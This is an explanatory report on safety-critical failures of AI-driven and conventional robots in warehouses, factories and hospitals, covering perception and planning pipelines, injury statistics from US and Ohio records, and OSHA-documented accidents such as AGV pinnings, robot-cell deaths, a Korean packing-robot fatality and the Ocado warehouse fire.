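# Safety-critical failures of AI-driven robots in logistics, healthcare and other workplaces, and the regulation of human oversight

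## What is an AI-driven robot, and when is its failure safety-critical?

An AI-driven robot is a robot that uses a model learned from data for at least part of its perception, planning or movement. Some carry shelves and parcels through warehouses, some pick objects out of a jumbled pile, and a small but growing number walk on two legs. A failure is safety-critical if it can lead directly to injury, which most failures can't. A transport robot that misreads an image may stop in front of a shadow and lose a minute, or it may mistake a kneeling worker for a low stack of boxes and break the worker's leg.

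Not all robots are AI-driven. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy, and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. This definition does not require a robot to learn, and for decades hardly any workplace robots did.

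The classic factory arm works without it. A programmer teaches the arm a path, point by point, and the arm repeats that path thousands of times a day behind a fence. It doesn't need to see, so if someone leaves a ladder in the way, the arm hits the ladder. That is tolerable because the fence keeps people out, and because an engineer can watch the whole movement once and know what the next ten thousand repetitions will look like. An engineer can't predict an AI-driven robot's movements this way, because each one depends on how a model interprets a scene that keeps changing.

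### The machines

Factories worldwide were using five million industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Most are robotic arms. Many still repeat a preset path, but some now choose their own movements. Amazon's Cardinal, for example, uses computer vision and machine learning to select one package from a pile, lift it, read its label and put it in a cart, according to Vision Systems Design's *Amazon is Testing an Autonomous and Collaborative Robot*.

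Transport robots are either automated guided vehicles (AGVs) or autonomous mobile robots (AMRs). An AGV follows a fixed path, which the December 2025 draft revision of the vocabulary standard (ISO, 2025) describes as indicated by markers or external guidance commands. An AMR plans its own route. Amazon has used both. According to The Robot Report, its Kiva vehicles operate in caged-off areas, while the newer Proteus slides under the same sort of cart but moves freely among employees, so it has to adapt to unexpected changes around it. Amazon attributes this ability to "advanced safety, perception, and navigation technology", which doesn't specify how much of the software is learned. Hospital delivery robots are also AMRs, but they work in corridors among patients and visitors instead of trained warehouse staff.

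Humanoids, which have a head, arms and usually legs, are the newest group. Makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, compared with 117,500 transport and logistics robots, according to the federation's figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most humanoid applications are still specialised, and many need a person to control the robot remotely. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

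Most surgical robots in operating rooms copy a surgeon's hand movements and decide little for themselves. The ISO draft gives a remotely driven manipulator as an example of a "robotic device", which lacks part of what makes a robot, so on a strict reading many of the machines commonly called surgical robots are not robots. We can learn little about AI from an accident with such a machine unless a learned model performed part of the task.

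The same caution applies to the sales figures, which include arms, carts and humanoids without showing which machines use learned models.

### From camera image to wheel command

*Tuning ROS 2 for Energy-Efficient Navigation* (2026) describes a routine task in which an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) leaves its charging station, crosses a warehouse floor and stops at a shelf. The distance is about 6 metres on the smaller of two floor plans and 18 on the larger, and obstacles can appear after the robot has set off. The robot runs ROS 2, a widely used open-source toolkit for robots, with its navigation package Nav2. Engineers usually describe the robot's work as a sequence of perceiving, planning and acting.

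A robot first has to perceive its surroundings. A laser scanner (lidar) measures the distance to objects its beam hits, but on many robots the beam scans at only one height, so it can miss a raised shelf or the top of a table. The shop-stocking robot in *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) therefore also uses depth data from a camera in its head to detect elevated objects that the lidar misses. To work out where it is, the robot compares its sensor readings with a stored map and combines the result with measurements of how far it has travelled and turned.

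Planning happens at two scales. A route planner searches the stored map for a cheap path to the shelf, where squares close to an obstacle cost more. Then a local planner picks the next movement. In *Autonomous Navigation System for Library Service Robot Based on Unitree Go2 Edu* (2026) it does so by scoring candidate pairs of forward speed *v* and turning speed *ω*:

*G(v, ω) = α · head(v, ω) + β · dist(v, ω) + γ · vel(v, ω)*

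The first term rewards heading towards the goal, the second rewards keeping clear of obstacles and the third rewards speed. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts, so raising β makes the robot keep farther from obstacles. The pair with the highest score becomes the command, and the motor controller converts it into wheel speeds.

All this repeats many times a minute, at different rates. *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026) describes a self-balancing wheelchair that uses the same navigation package. It is set to plan a route once a second, update its local obstacle map five times a second, issue twenty commands a second, and travel at a desired speed of 0.65 metres per second. At that speed, the wheelchair rolls 13 centimetres between updates of the obstacle map. With its deceleration limited to 0.70 metres per second squared, it needs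 about another 30 centimetres to stop. If an object appears just after an update, the wheelchair can therefore travel more than 40 centimetres towards it before stopping, not counting processing time.

None of these steps needs a learned model. The route search and the scoring formula are ordinary code that an engineer can trace, and an AMR that uses nothing else is autonomous without being AI-driven. When an AMR does use learning, it is typically to interpret camera images, with a neural network trained on labelled pictures to distinguish people, pallets and bare floor. A learned model can also replace the local planner. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues, 2026) combines a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) with conventional mapping and planning, plus a separate safety filter.

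A single model can also replace most of the chain. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot movements. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in such systems, describes end-to-end models as already driving high-level behaviour. A robot that uses a VLA can be harder to check because there may be no label between the image and the movement for an engineer to inspect. With a learned recogniser and a conventional planner, the engineer can look at that label and see, for example, that the network labelled a person as a pallet.

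### Unfamiliar scenes

A learned model is most reliable on scenes like those in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. For example, if the recogniser learned from pictures of brown cartons under daylight lamps, and the warehouse then switches to black shrink-wrap and dims the lights at night, every image the robot receives will differ slightly from the training images, even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

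An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, that design and testing did not cover. Kneeling workers and dark coats are both common, but a worker in a dark coat kneeling against a black-wrapped pallet at the end of an aisle may occur only twice a year, and perhaps never in the training pictures. Many surprises are more mundane. Vision Systems Design quotes a complaint that people leave things around the warehouse. The robot cannot move the obstruction aside as a person would, so it waits for an employee. This edge case is harmless because the robot detected the object.

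### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The robot on its way to the shelf can fail in two ways. The first is a fault, where a part breaks or the code is wrong. For example, a camera cable may work loose, or a programmer may have confused metres with centimetres. The second is what engineers call a functional insufficiency. In the case of the kneeling worker, the camera delivers a sharp picture, the software runs as written and the motors respond correctly, but the robot drives at the worker because the network classed the person as part of the pallet.

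The term comes from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that ISO (2022) published after carmakers encountered the problem in automated driving. It covers hazards in systems that have no faults in the older sense, for instance when a function cannot correctly perceive its surroundings, and it highlights machine learning as an area of concern. The insufficiency can be in the specification, if it omits the fact that people kneel in aisles, or in the performance, if the specification includes this but the recogniser isn't good enough. Either kind can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, here the dark coat against the dark wrap, activates it.

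The line between the two is not always clear. ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists image saturation and lost camera frames together under "sensors" in its table of failure modes by layer, although a camera blinded by low sun is not broken and one that drops frames may well be. The distinction is still useful because the two problems call for different remedies.

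Older safety engineering deals mainly with faults, because hardware fails at random, at rates engineers can measure. By testing enough relays, they can learn roughly how often one sticks, and they can fit a second relay to cover for the first. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that this reasoning fits software badly, because bugs are systematic rather than random, and fits learned models even worse. A second copy of the same recogniser would misjudge the same coat. Failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers consider what would happen if each part failed, doesn't help much either, because here no part has failed.

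ISO 26262, the older functional-safety standard for cars, assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls that approach "inward looking" and argues that assessors should also look outwards, at the limits of sensors and perception. The assumption was sound for the robot arm behind the fence, because its intended movement was a taught path that someone had checked. But when a robot works out its movements as it goes, nobody knows in advance whether its intended function is safe.

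Feng and colleagues divide the history of robot safety into three stages. Functional safety, with standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, guards against component failures and software faults. When robot arms began working beside people instead of inside cages, physical safety added limits on the force and pressure of contact. Behavioural safety, the latest and least codified stage, concerns harm caused by the robot's own decisions. Each stage adds to the earlier ones, so a robot with a vision-language-action (VLA) model still needs working brakes.

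ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe, so it has a category for triggering conditions that nobody has thought of. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the standard expressly accounts for unknown situations absent from the training data and gives a method for reducing their number and effect. But it is a road-vehicle standard, so it does not bind people who build warehouse or hospital robots, though they borrow its vocabulary. A draft revision of ISO 12100, ISO's basic standard on risk for machinery in general, now also includes the main safety implications of machine learning in its scope.

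### Safety functions and safe states

That draft defines a safety function as one "whose failure can result in an immediate increase of the risk(s)". The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines it similarly. The usual example on an AMR is a scanner that stops the wheels when anything enters a zone around the robot, regardless of what the navigation software commands. If the scanner fails, the robot may keep driving normally, but the scanner no longer protects people who step in front of it.

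Failures outside safety functions can also be safety-critical. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues this from case studies of driver-assistance systems, in which weak AI perception produced dangerous behaviour even in components that the developers' safety classification had placed in its lowest class. Similarly, a recogniser used only to help with route planning can still steer a robot at somebody. Whether that ends in injury then depends on whether an independent safety function covers the situation.

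A safe state is a condition in which the robot no longer endangers anyone. A cart is usually safe when it stands still. The self-balancing wheelchair has to stand still with its motors running, because switching it off would tip it over with its passenger. A two-legged humanoid has the same problem, and a surgical arm holding an instrument inside a patient arguably has a worse one.

Fail-safe design means that a fault brings the machine to its safe state. On the wheelchair, for example, the system sends a stop command if no new command arrives for a quarter of a second, so the wheelchair stops if the planner crashes. This kind of fail-safe can miss a functional insufficiency. A planner that is running but mistaken still sends its twenty commands a second on time, so the system does not send a stop command even though the planner's commands are wrong.

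In a protective stop, a safety function automatically halts the robot's motion, and the robot keeps its place in the program so that it can restart. A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action, such as pressing the red button.

### Three positions for the human

The red button is part of human oversight, the arrangements that let a person understand, supervise, correct or stop a system in use. People use the term "human oversight" for at least three different jobs.

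In the first, a person approves each action before the robot carries it out. A surgeon might look at a planned cut on a screen and confirm it. In the second, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when one employee keeps an eye on a dozen delivery robots from a control room. In the third, a person only sets limits beforehand, such as a top speed, a map of forbidden aisles or a list of permitted tasks, and then leaves the robot to it. (A person who drives the robot remotely is doing something else again. That person is the one choosing the movements.)

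How much a person approves depends on what counts as an "action". Nobody can approve twenty wheel commands a second, so approval has to apply to something larger, like "go to shelf 14". Everything the robot does on the way there then falls under one of the other two arrangements. A single robot can combine all three: a manager draws the forbidden zones, a dispatcher approves the trip, and a worker on the floor is close enough to press the button.

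In the ISO draft's "semi-autonomous mode", human input and the robot's program act at the same time, and either may override the other. For example, the person may take over the steering, but the robot may still block a command that would drive it into a wall.

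## How often do robots injure people at work, and how often is AI involved?

Robots kill one or two workers a year in the United States, as far as researchers have been able to count. By comparison, 5,070 people there died of injuries at work in 2024, according to J. J. Keller's *Workplace fatalities fell 4 percent in 2024 as overdose deaths declined* (2026). Non-fatal robot injuries are much more common, but there is no reliable total. Nobody knows how many of these accidents involved AI, because the records don't show which robots used a learned model.

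### Deaths

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years. It used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a national register that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

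Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, and where the description names the job, it is usually a small one, such as clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or working out why the robot had stopped. If a worker enters the cage with the power still on and clears a jam, the arm may resume its program. A robot can kill someone this way without AI, and Layne thought that most of the cases involved traditional industrial robots. The long-standing remedy is to shut off the power completely and lock the switch before anyone goes in.

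Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions from 1992 to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones. This increase may only reflect more detailed descriptions rather than a worsening problem. From 2011, the bureau gave coders much more space for descriptions, and the share that name the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%.

The number of recorded deaths also depends on the source. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports that a search of incident reports at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, found 27 robot-related deaths in the 30 years from 1984 to 2013. Layne found 32 in just 21 of those years, 1992 to 2012. Layne's figure is probably too low as well, because the keyword list left out terms like "manipulator" and "AMR".

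### Severe injuries

OSHA's severe injury reports are the best national source on injuries that workers usually survive. Employers must file one when an injured worker is admitted to hospital as an inpatient or loses a body part or an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015–2022.

Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. This difference makes sense because a stationary robot's arm can close on a hand or swing at chest height, while a mobile robot runs into whatever is near the floor. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, which uses OSHA injury data to set its severity scale, lists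 pinching and pinning among the most frequent ways stationary robots injure people.

Sanders and colleagues also examined the reports to identify the task under way, what triggered each accident and what contributed to it. They recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, because a system that recognises only whole bodies can miss fingers reaching into a gripper. They also ask for more structured and detailed accident descriptions. Someone reporting an accident to the regulator will record that the robot crushed a finger, but may not think to record whether its camera had detected the finger.

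### Compensation claims in Ohio

Most robot injuries are not severe enough to meet the national reporting threshold. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims in Ohio alone. The lowest annual count was 29, whereas the national severe injury reports average about ten robot accidents a year. Three reviewers selected the 1,076 claims by reading 2,399 that matched a keyword list.

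Most of the injuries were fairly minor. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Contact with objects and equipment led to 58% of the claims, overexertion and similar strains to 21%, and falls, slips and trips to 11%. Six workers with permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

A robot-related claim doesn't always mean that a robot did something. In 202 of the claims, nearly a fifth, the robot had no power at the time. People hurt their backs lifting robot parts and strained muscles loading workpieces for a machine that was working normally.

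Fixed-base robots account for 87% of the claims and mobile ones for 6%. The study also classifies 76% of the robots as "collaborative" and 3% as "autonomous/automatic", with the rest undetermined. "Collaborative" covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, so a robot with this label isn't necessarily one of the newer arms designed for contact with people. An "autonomous" robot isn't necessarily AI-driven either. The study's example is an automated guided vehicle, which may contain no learned model. Its wheel ran over the hand of a worker who had reached under it for a safety switch.

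Claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues plausibly suggest that safety standards and better technology helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they did not have reliable employee counts for all employers. The series also ends in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for part of the year.

Only four claims in twenty years came from transportation, warehousing and utilities. This is weak evidence that robotic warehouses are safe, because big ones usually belong to very large employers, most of which insure themselves and are not covered by the state insurer. Claims from temporary workers can also be counted under a different sector from the one where they worked. Of the 158 claims in the services sector, 98 came from agency workers in manufacturing settings.

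### Why a count can't rank robots by danger

Sanders and colleagues found more than twice as many accidents with stationary robots as with mobile ones. The count doesn't adjust for how many robots of each kind were in use or how much time people spent near them, so it doesn't show that stationary robots are twice as dangerous.

*World Robotics 2021* estimated that US factories had more than 310,000 industrial robots, according to EHS Today's *OSHA, Trade Group Update Safety Guide for Working with Robots*. Suppose that all of them were stationary, that their number stayed the same for all eight years, and that there were also 50,000 mobile robots. The number of mobile robots is invented, as are the hours that follow. A person is within reach of each stationary robot for six minutes a day, since it normally works behind a fence, and within reach of each mobile robot for four hours a day. Both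 kinds work 250 days a year.

| Measure | Stationary | Mobile | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, 2015–2022 | 54 | 23 | Stationary, about 2 times |
| Accidents per 100,000 robots per year | 2.2 | 5.8 | Mobile, about 3 times |
| Accidents per million hours with a person in reach | 0.87 | 0.06 | Stationary, about 15 times |

All three rows use the same 77 accidents, but stationary robots rank first in the top and bottom rows and mobile robots rank first in the middle one. The rankings depend on the assumptions. If there were more than about 132,000 mobile robots, for example, stationary robots would rank first in the middle row too. The hours matter most to someone deciding whether to work beside a machine, and none of these sources recorded them.

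Some figures do measure accidents per robot. Universal Robots' blog post *Improvements in robot application safety* estimates that accidents per robot in Germany fell by roughly 6–7% a year. It also reports that robots were involved in 169 of the 35,732 notable accidents with stationary machinery there in 2018. The company makes robot arms and so has an interest in the result, though the direction matches Ohio's. Accidents per robot can fall because each robot is safer or because each new robot has fewer people around it.

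### Robotic and conventional warehouses

The accidents discussed so far are ones in which somebody noticed a robot, but a robot can also contribute to an injury without touching anyone. In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves to a worker standing at a station, who picks items from them. The worker no longer walks miles of aisles, but the next shelf arrives as soon as the last one leaves. Carrier Management (2020), citing an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reports that workers were expected to pick about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. If a worker develops a shoulder injury after six months of this work, the injury report may not mention a robot, in which case a keyword search won't find it.

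Comparing whole warehouses avoids this problem because it counts every injury, whatever the cause. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes how Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran did this with yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres for 2016–2020. Robotic automation was associated with a 40% lower rate of severe injuries (those that made an employee miss days of work) and a 77% higher rate of non-severe ones.

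These percentages can't simply be added to get the net change in injuries, because they apply to different starting numbers. A warehouse with 6 severe and 2 non-severe injuries per 100 workers would go from 8 in total to about 7, while one with 2 severe and 6 non-severe would go from 8 to about 12. The results are also associations. Amazon chose which sites to automate, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the gap.

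The way employers classify injuries is a further difficulty. If an employer gives an injured worker lighter duties instead of time off, the injury counts as non-severe on this definition. Amazon seems to have many such cases. The Nation (2024) reports 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 employees at the company, against 1.6 in the rest of the warehouse industry. Amazon replied that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors use different codes. These figures do not show whether robotic sites used light duty more than conventional ones. If they did, some of the apparent shift from severe to non-severe injuries would be due to how the injuries were classified.

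Amazon denies that its robots make work more dangerous. It says that in 2022 both its recordable injury rate and its lost-time rate were lower at robotic sites than at others. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, had found higher injury rates at the robotic sites in data for 2017–2020. Both findings could be true because they cover different years, but Amazon's is the company's own comparison for a single year. According to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a news report that draws on the BBC, Amazon calls conclusions like the coalition's flawed and outdated. The company says that since 2019 its global recordable rate has fallen by 43% and its lost-time rate by 70%.

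Those trends are company-wide, so they can't settle whether robotic sites are safer than conventional ones. Neither can the newer figures from the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition. Its *Failure To Deliver* (2025) puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of its warehouse peers, but Amazon differs from those peers in more than its robots, including how fast it expects people to work.

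Outside warehouses, some evidence links robots to fewer injuries. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers. This is a large effect, and the straightforward explanation is that robots take over heavy or dangerous jobs, so people no longer get hurt doing them. The fall in severe injuries that Burtch and colleagues found could have the same cause. How the remaining workers fare depends a good deal on the pace managers set, which is a choice about work rather than a malfunction.

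Amazon had more than one million robots by October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reported renewed scrutiny over the 77% figure. That figure describes warehouses in 2016–2020, and Amazon only began testing Robin, an arm that uses machine learning to choose its grip on parcels, in 2021. The finding is therefore mostly about what happens to people when machines bring them work faster, and it would probably hold for shelf-carrying robots that don't use machine learning.

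### Looking for AI in the records

Official coding has improved slightly. Starting with data for 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a code, "Autonomous or robotic system failure", for factors that contributed to an injury. The bureau's list of major changes includes no code for AI. An injury involving a loose cable and one involving object-recognition software that mistook a kneeling worker for a pallet could both receive the new code, if anyone identified the software's mistake. Many of the deaths that Layne counted might not qualify, because a robot arm that resumes its program after a worker clears a jam hasn't failed in the ordinary sense. The revision also makes trends harder to follow, since the bureau's *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual* treats the 2023 data as a break in the series.

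Washington State's fatality investigators still search injury data and inspectors' reports for keywords, according to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, a post from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute. The post says that a standard classification for robot injuries would make cases easier to find and monitor. None of these systems covers patients hurt during robotic surgery, because they aren't workers. Medical regulators collect those reports separately.

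Counting claims that involve "mobile" or "autonomous" robots is a poor way to measure AI involvement. In Ohio, this would give between 3% and 6% of claims, but it would include AGVs with no learned model and leave out any fixed arm that used one to pick objects from a pile. Reviewers labelled 34 claims autonomous or automatic and could not determine the collaboration type in another 227.

The data are also old. Layne's end in 2017, Ohio's in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022, so they mostly cover robots from before the recent spread of learned models. These studies don't count AI-related injuries, and even if they did, a low count from those years would be weak evidence about the robots at work in 2026.

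Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports. This would take little effort and would often let a researcher look up whether the machine used machine learning. The model number wouldn't be enough by itself, because a software update can change how a robot detects people without changing that number. To connect an injury to a learned model, an investigator would also need the software version and a log of what the robot detected just before the accident. Calculating a rate of such injuries would also require recording the hours that people spend near these machines.

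## What went wrong in warehouses, factories and public demonstrations?

Investigators have not shown that a learned model caused any of the accidents described here. Most of the machines were repeating a fixed cycle or following a programmed route. Where a learned model may have been running, the published accounts don't show what it did. The accidents still matter for AI-driven robots because those robots depend on many of the same safeguards, such as forbidden zones, obstacle sensors, gates and stop buttons.

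Regulators or official investigators described most of the American factory and warehouse accidents, sometimes in only a few sentences. The evidence on the humanoids is mainly videos, news reports and one lawsuit.

### A forbidden area becomes free

On 24 May 2019, a worker in the United States was labelling pallets beside a Messersi automated guided vehicle (AGV). The AGV's software had excluded the area where she was working, but someone had changed the area's setting to "free". The AGV therefore brought in a pallet full of tiles and pinned her between that pallet and another. A coworker tried to press the emergency stop on the back of the vehicle, "but it failed". The woman dislocated and fractured her hip. This account comes from OSHA's accident summary 116785.015, as reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register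 of robot incidents.

The AGV went where its settings allowed, so the dangerous mistake was made before it moved. People oversaw the AGV by setting limits in advance, and someone removed one of those limits while the worker was still in the area it protected. OSHA doesn't identify who changed the setting, or say whether anyone checked the area or warned the people in it. It also doesn't mention a sensor that should have detected her.

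It is also unclear whether the emergency stop malfunctioned, because "it failed" could mean that the button didn't work or that the coworker tried to press it and couldn't. In an accident like this one, even a working button can only stop the vehicle, not remove a pallet from the person under it.

Nothing in the summary suggests that a learned model was involved. But an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) can also have forbidden areas on its map. If an operator redraws those areas, anyone there depends on the robot's ability to detect people.

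### Robots that move with someone inside

A conventional robot can kill someone without any change to its software. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell, the enclosed area around industrial robots, to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to test the adjustment. Three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into the space around one of them. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds parts in place, and a probe on the jig pierced the skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces this account from OSHA's summary 104653.015.

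The worker had asked for this restart and expected it, but apparently misjudged where the robot would be a few seconds later. Locking off the power doesn't help with this part of the job, because the robot needs power to run the cycle being watched. Industrial robots usually have a slow manual mode for work at close range, but OSHA doesn't mention which mode the operator used or any device that should have stopped the robot when the worker stepped in.

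Two other OSHA summaries describe similar accidents. In June 2017, a worker entered a cell to adjust guide rails, and the robot cycled and pinned the worker against a conveyor, puncturing the worker's chest, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*. In February 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser went into a machine and closed its door. The robotic arm then struck the worker and ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

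That door had an interlock, a switch that normally prevents a machine from running while its door is open. The switch detects only the door's position, so it can't protect someone who is inside with the door closed. The worker had shut the door from the inside, so the interlock may have been working perfectly even though it no longer protected them.

In a fourth case, in 2015, a driverless forklift restarted automatically and killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling company in Washington State. The forklift navigated using lasers and reflectors placed around the warehouse. When its sensors detected an obstruction, it sounded an alarm and stopped, then started again once the obstruction was gone. The manufacturer told users to trigger the emergency stop before removing any obstruction.

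State investigators, whose findings NIOSH summarises, inferred much of the sequence of events. They believe the man heard the alarm and went to pull away a piece of plastic stuck to the forks, without triggering the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the path the sensor covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift started again and the forks came down on him.

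On their account, the obstacle sensor worked as its designers intended, both when it stopped the forklift and when it found the path clear, but someone could still be in danger when the path was clear. The automatic restart saves labour, because otherwise someone would have to walk over and restart the forklift every time a scrap of plastic stopped it. But it also meant that the worker, by removing the obstruction, in effect gave the command to start.

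The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks. These are sensible, but they all rely on a worker remembering an extra step in a small job that probably looks harmless. If the forklift had waited for someone to press a button away from the forks, forgetting the step would have caused a delay rather than a death. An AI-driven robot that resumes automatically has the same problem, and better recognition would help only if its cameras covered the space under the forks.

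### The man who was holding a box

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, killed a robotics company employee in his forties who had come to check it. The robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

The first reports described a failure much like the one people fear from AI. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), relying on the Yonhap news agency's account of what police had said, reported that the robot had apparently malfunctioned and "identified the man as a box". The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* also reported that police believed the sensor had recognised him as a box.

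The police account soon changed. Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, said that the machine "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot" and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another, anonymous police official rejected the idea that the robot had confused a man with a box. Security video indicated that the man had approached with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot, whose sensors were designed to identify boxes. Both statements appear in the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

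The later version is more credible because it draws on video and fits what Kang said about the machine, but it isn't a final finding. Police were still examining whether the robot had a technical defect, and the explanation about the box comes from an official who wasn't authorised to talk to reporters.

If that explanation is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, but nothing on the robot accounted for the person holding it. Police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine. That distinction is a little too simple, because somebody who comes to check a box-handling robot may well pick up a box to test it, and a designer could have planned for this. In ISO 21448's terms, this omission would be an insufficiency in the specification; that standard covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault. The news accounts don't mention a gate or a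 presence sensor that should have kept the arm still while he was within reach.

So this was an accident in which a robot failed to recognise a person, but it shouldn't be counted as an AI failure. Anyone who relied on the first day's reports would have counted it as one.

Like the worker who died in 2018, the man was dealing with a sensor. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list of accidents filed under the keyword "Robot", includes a case in which another worker broke a leg during a sensor adjustment in August 2020. Technicians often have to run a machine to test a sensor, and they can't safely rely on that sensor to protect them during the test. AI-driven robots tend to carry more cameras and scanners than older robot arms, so this work may become more common.

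### A second vehicle arrives

On 12 June 2021, a worker in the United States was working on an automated guided vehicle (AGV) when the forks of another AGV struck and broke his leg. OSHA's summary 138450.015, which The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* reproduces, gives little more detail. RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*, which presents OSHA injury data, almost certainly describes the same accident, because the date, machines and injury match. It places the accident at a Silgan Dispensing plant in Grandview, Missouri, and adds that the AGV he was working on had stalled.

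When a vehicle breaks down on a shared route, a repairer has to work where other vehicles drive. Shutting off the stalled AGV would protect him only from that AGV. The other vehicles would also have to detect him, or the traffic control software would have to keep them away. Neither account gives a reason why the second AGV didn't stop. It could have had a broken scanner, a blind spot at fork height or no suitable scanner. As in the tile accident, there is no sign that a learned model was involved.

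The accident is hard to find in OSHA's data because the agency classifies it as a strike by rolling equipment "other than powered vehicle", with handling machinery as the source of the injury. Neither category indicates that a driverless vehicle was involved.

OSHA's list for the keyword "Robot" also omits this accident and the one with the tiles. Its twenty entries from January 2019 to February 2024 include a worker who died of natural causes, but not the worker whose intestines a robotic arm ruptured in February 2019. A study that started from this list would miss all three injuries unless it also searched for other terms.

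### The Ocado fire in Andover

Robots can also cause damage without hitting anything. In February 2019, a fire destroyed a warehouse in Andover, in southern England, where the online grocer Ocado used robots to carry groceries. It burned for four days, and residents of nearby homes had to leave. The fire service and Ocado's insurers concluded that an electrical fault in a battery charging unit had set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. This was a hardware fault and did not involve the software that steers the robots.

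A burning lid led to the loss of a whole warehouse partly because of how the fire was detected and handled. According to the fire service's timeline, as given by IFSEC Global, the fire started at 01:41, but the detection system didn't pick it up as designed, and an engineer first noticed it 34 minutes later, at 02:15. BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that staff tried to fight the fire themselves and turned off the sprinklers, and that there was an hour's delay in calling the emergency services. Ocado put the cost at £100 million.

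In a provisional report, the fire service attributed the sprinklers' ineffectiveness to a mixture of system failure and human factors. Logistics Matters' *Ocado fire* describes the report as a defence of the service's own tactics. The report also asked members of the Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority to reaffirm an existing policy statement on sprinklers. The service therefore had some interest in showing that neither its crews nor sprinklers in general were to blame, so its criticism of the staff deserves a little caution, though that interest wouldn't account for the fire going undetected for its first half hour.

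Human oversight also failed in the Andover fire, when staff used their power to override an automatic safeguard and switched off the sprinklers. Giving people more control over a system helps only if they know enough about the situation to use it well.

### Humanoids among spectators and engineers

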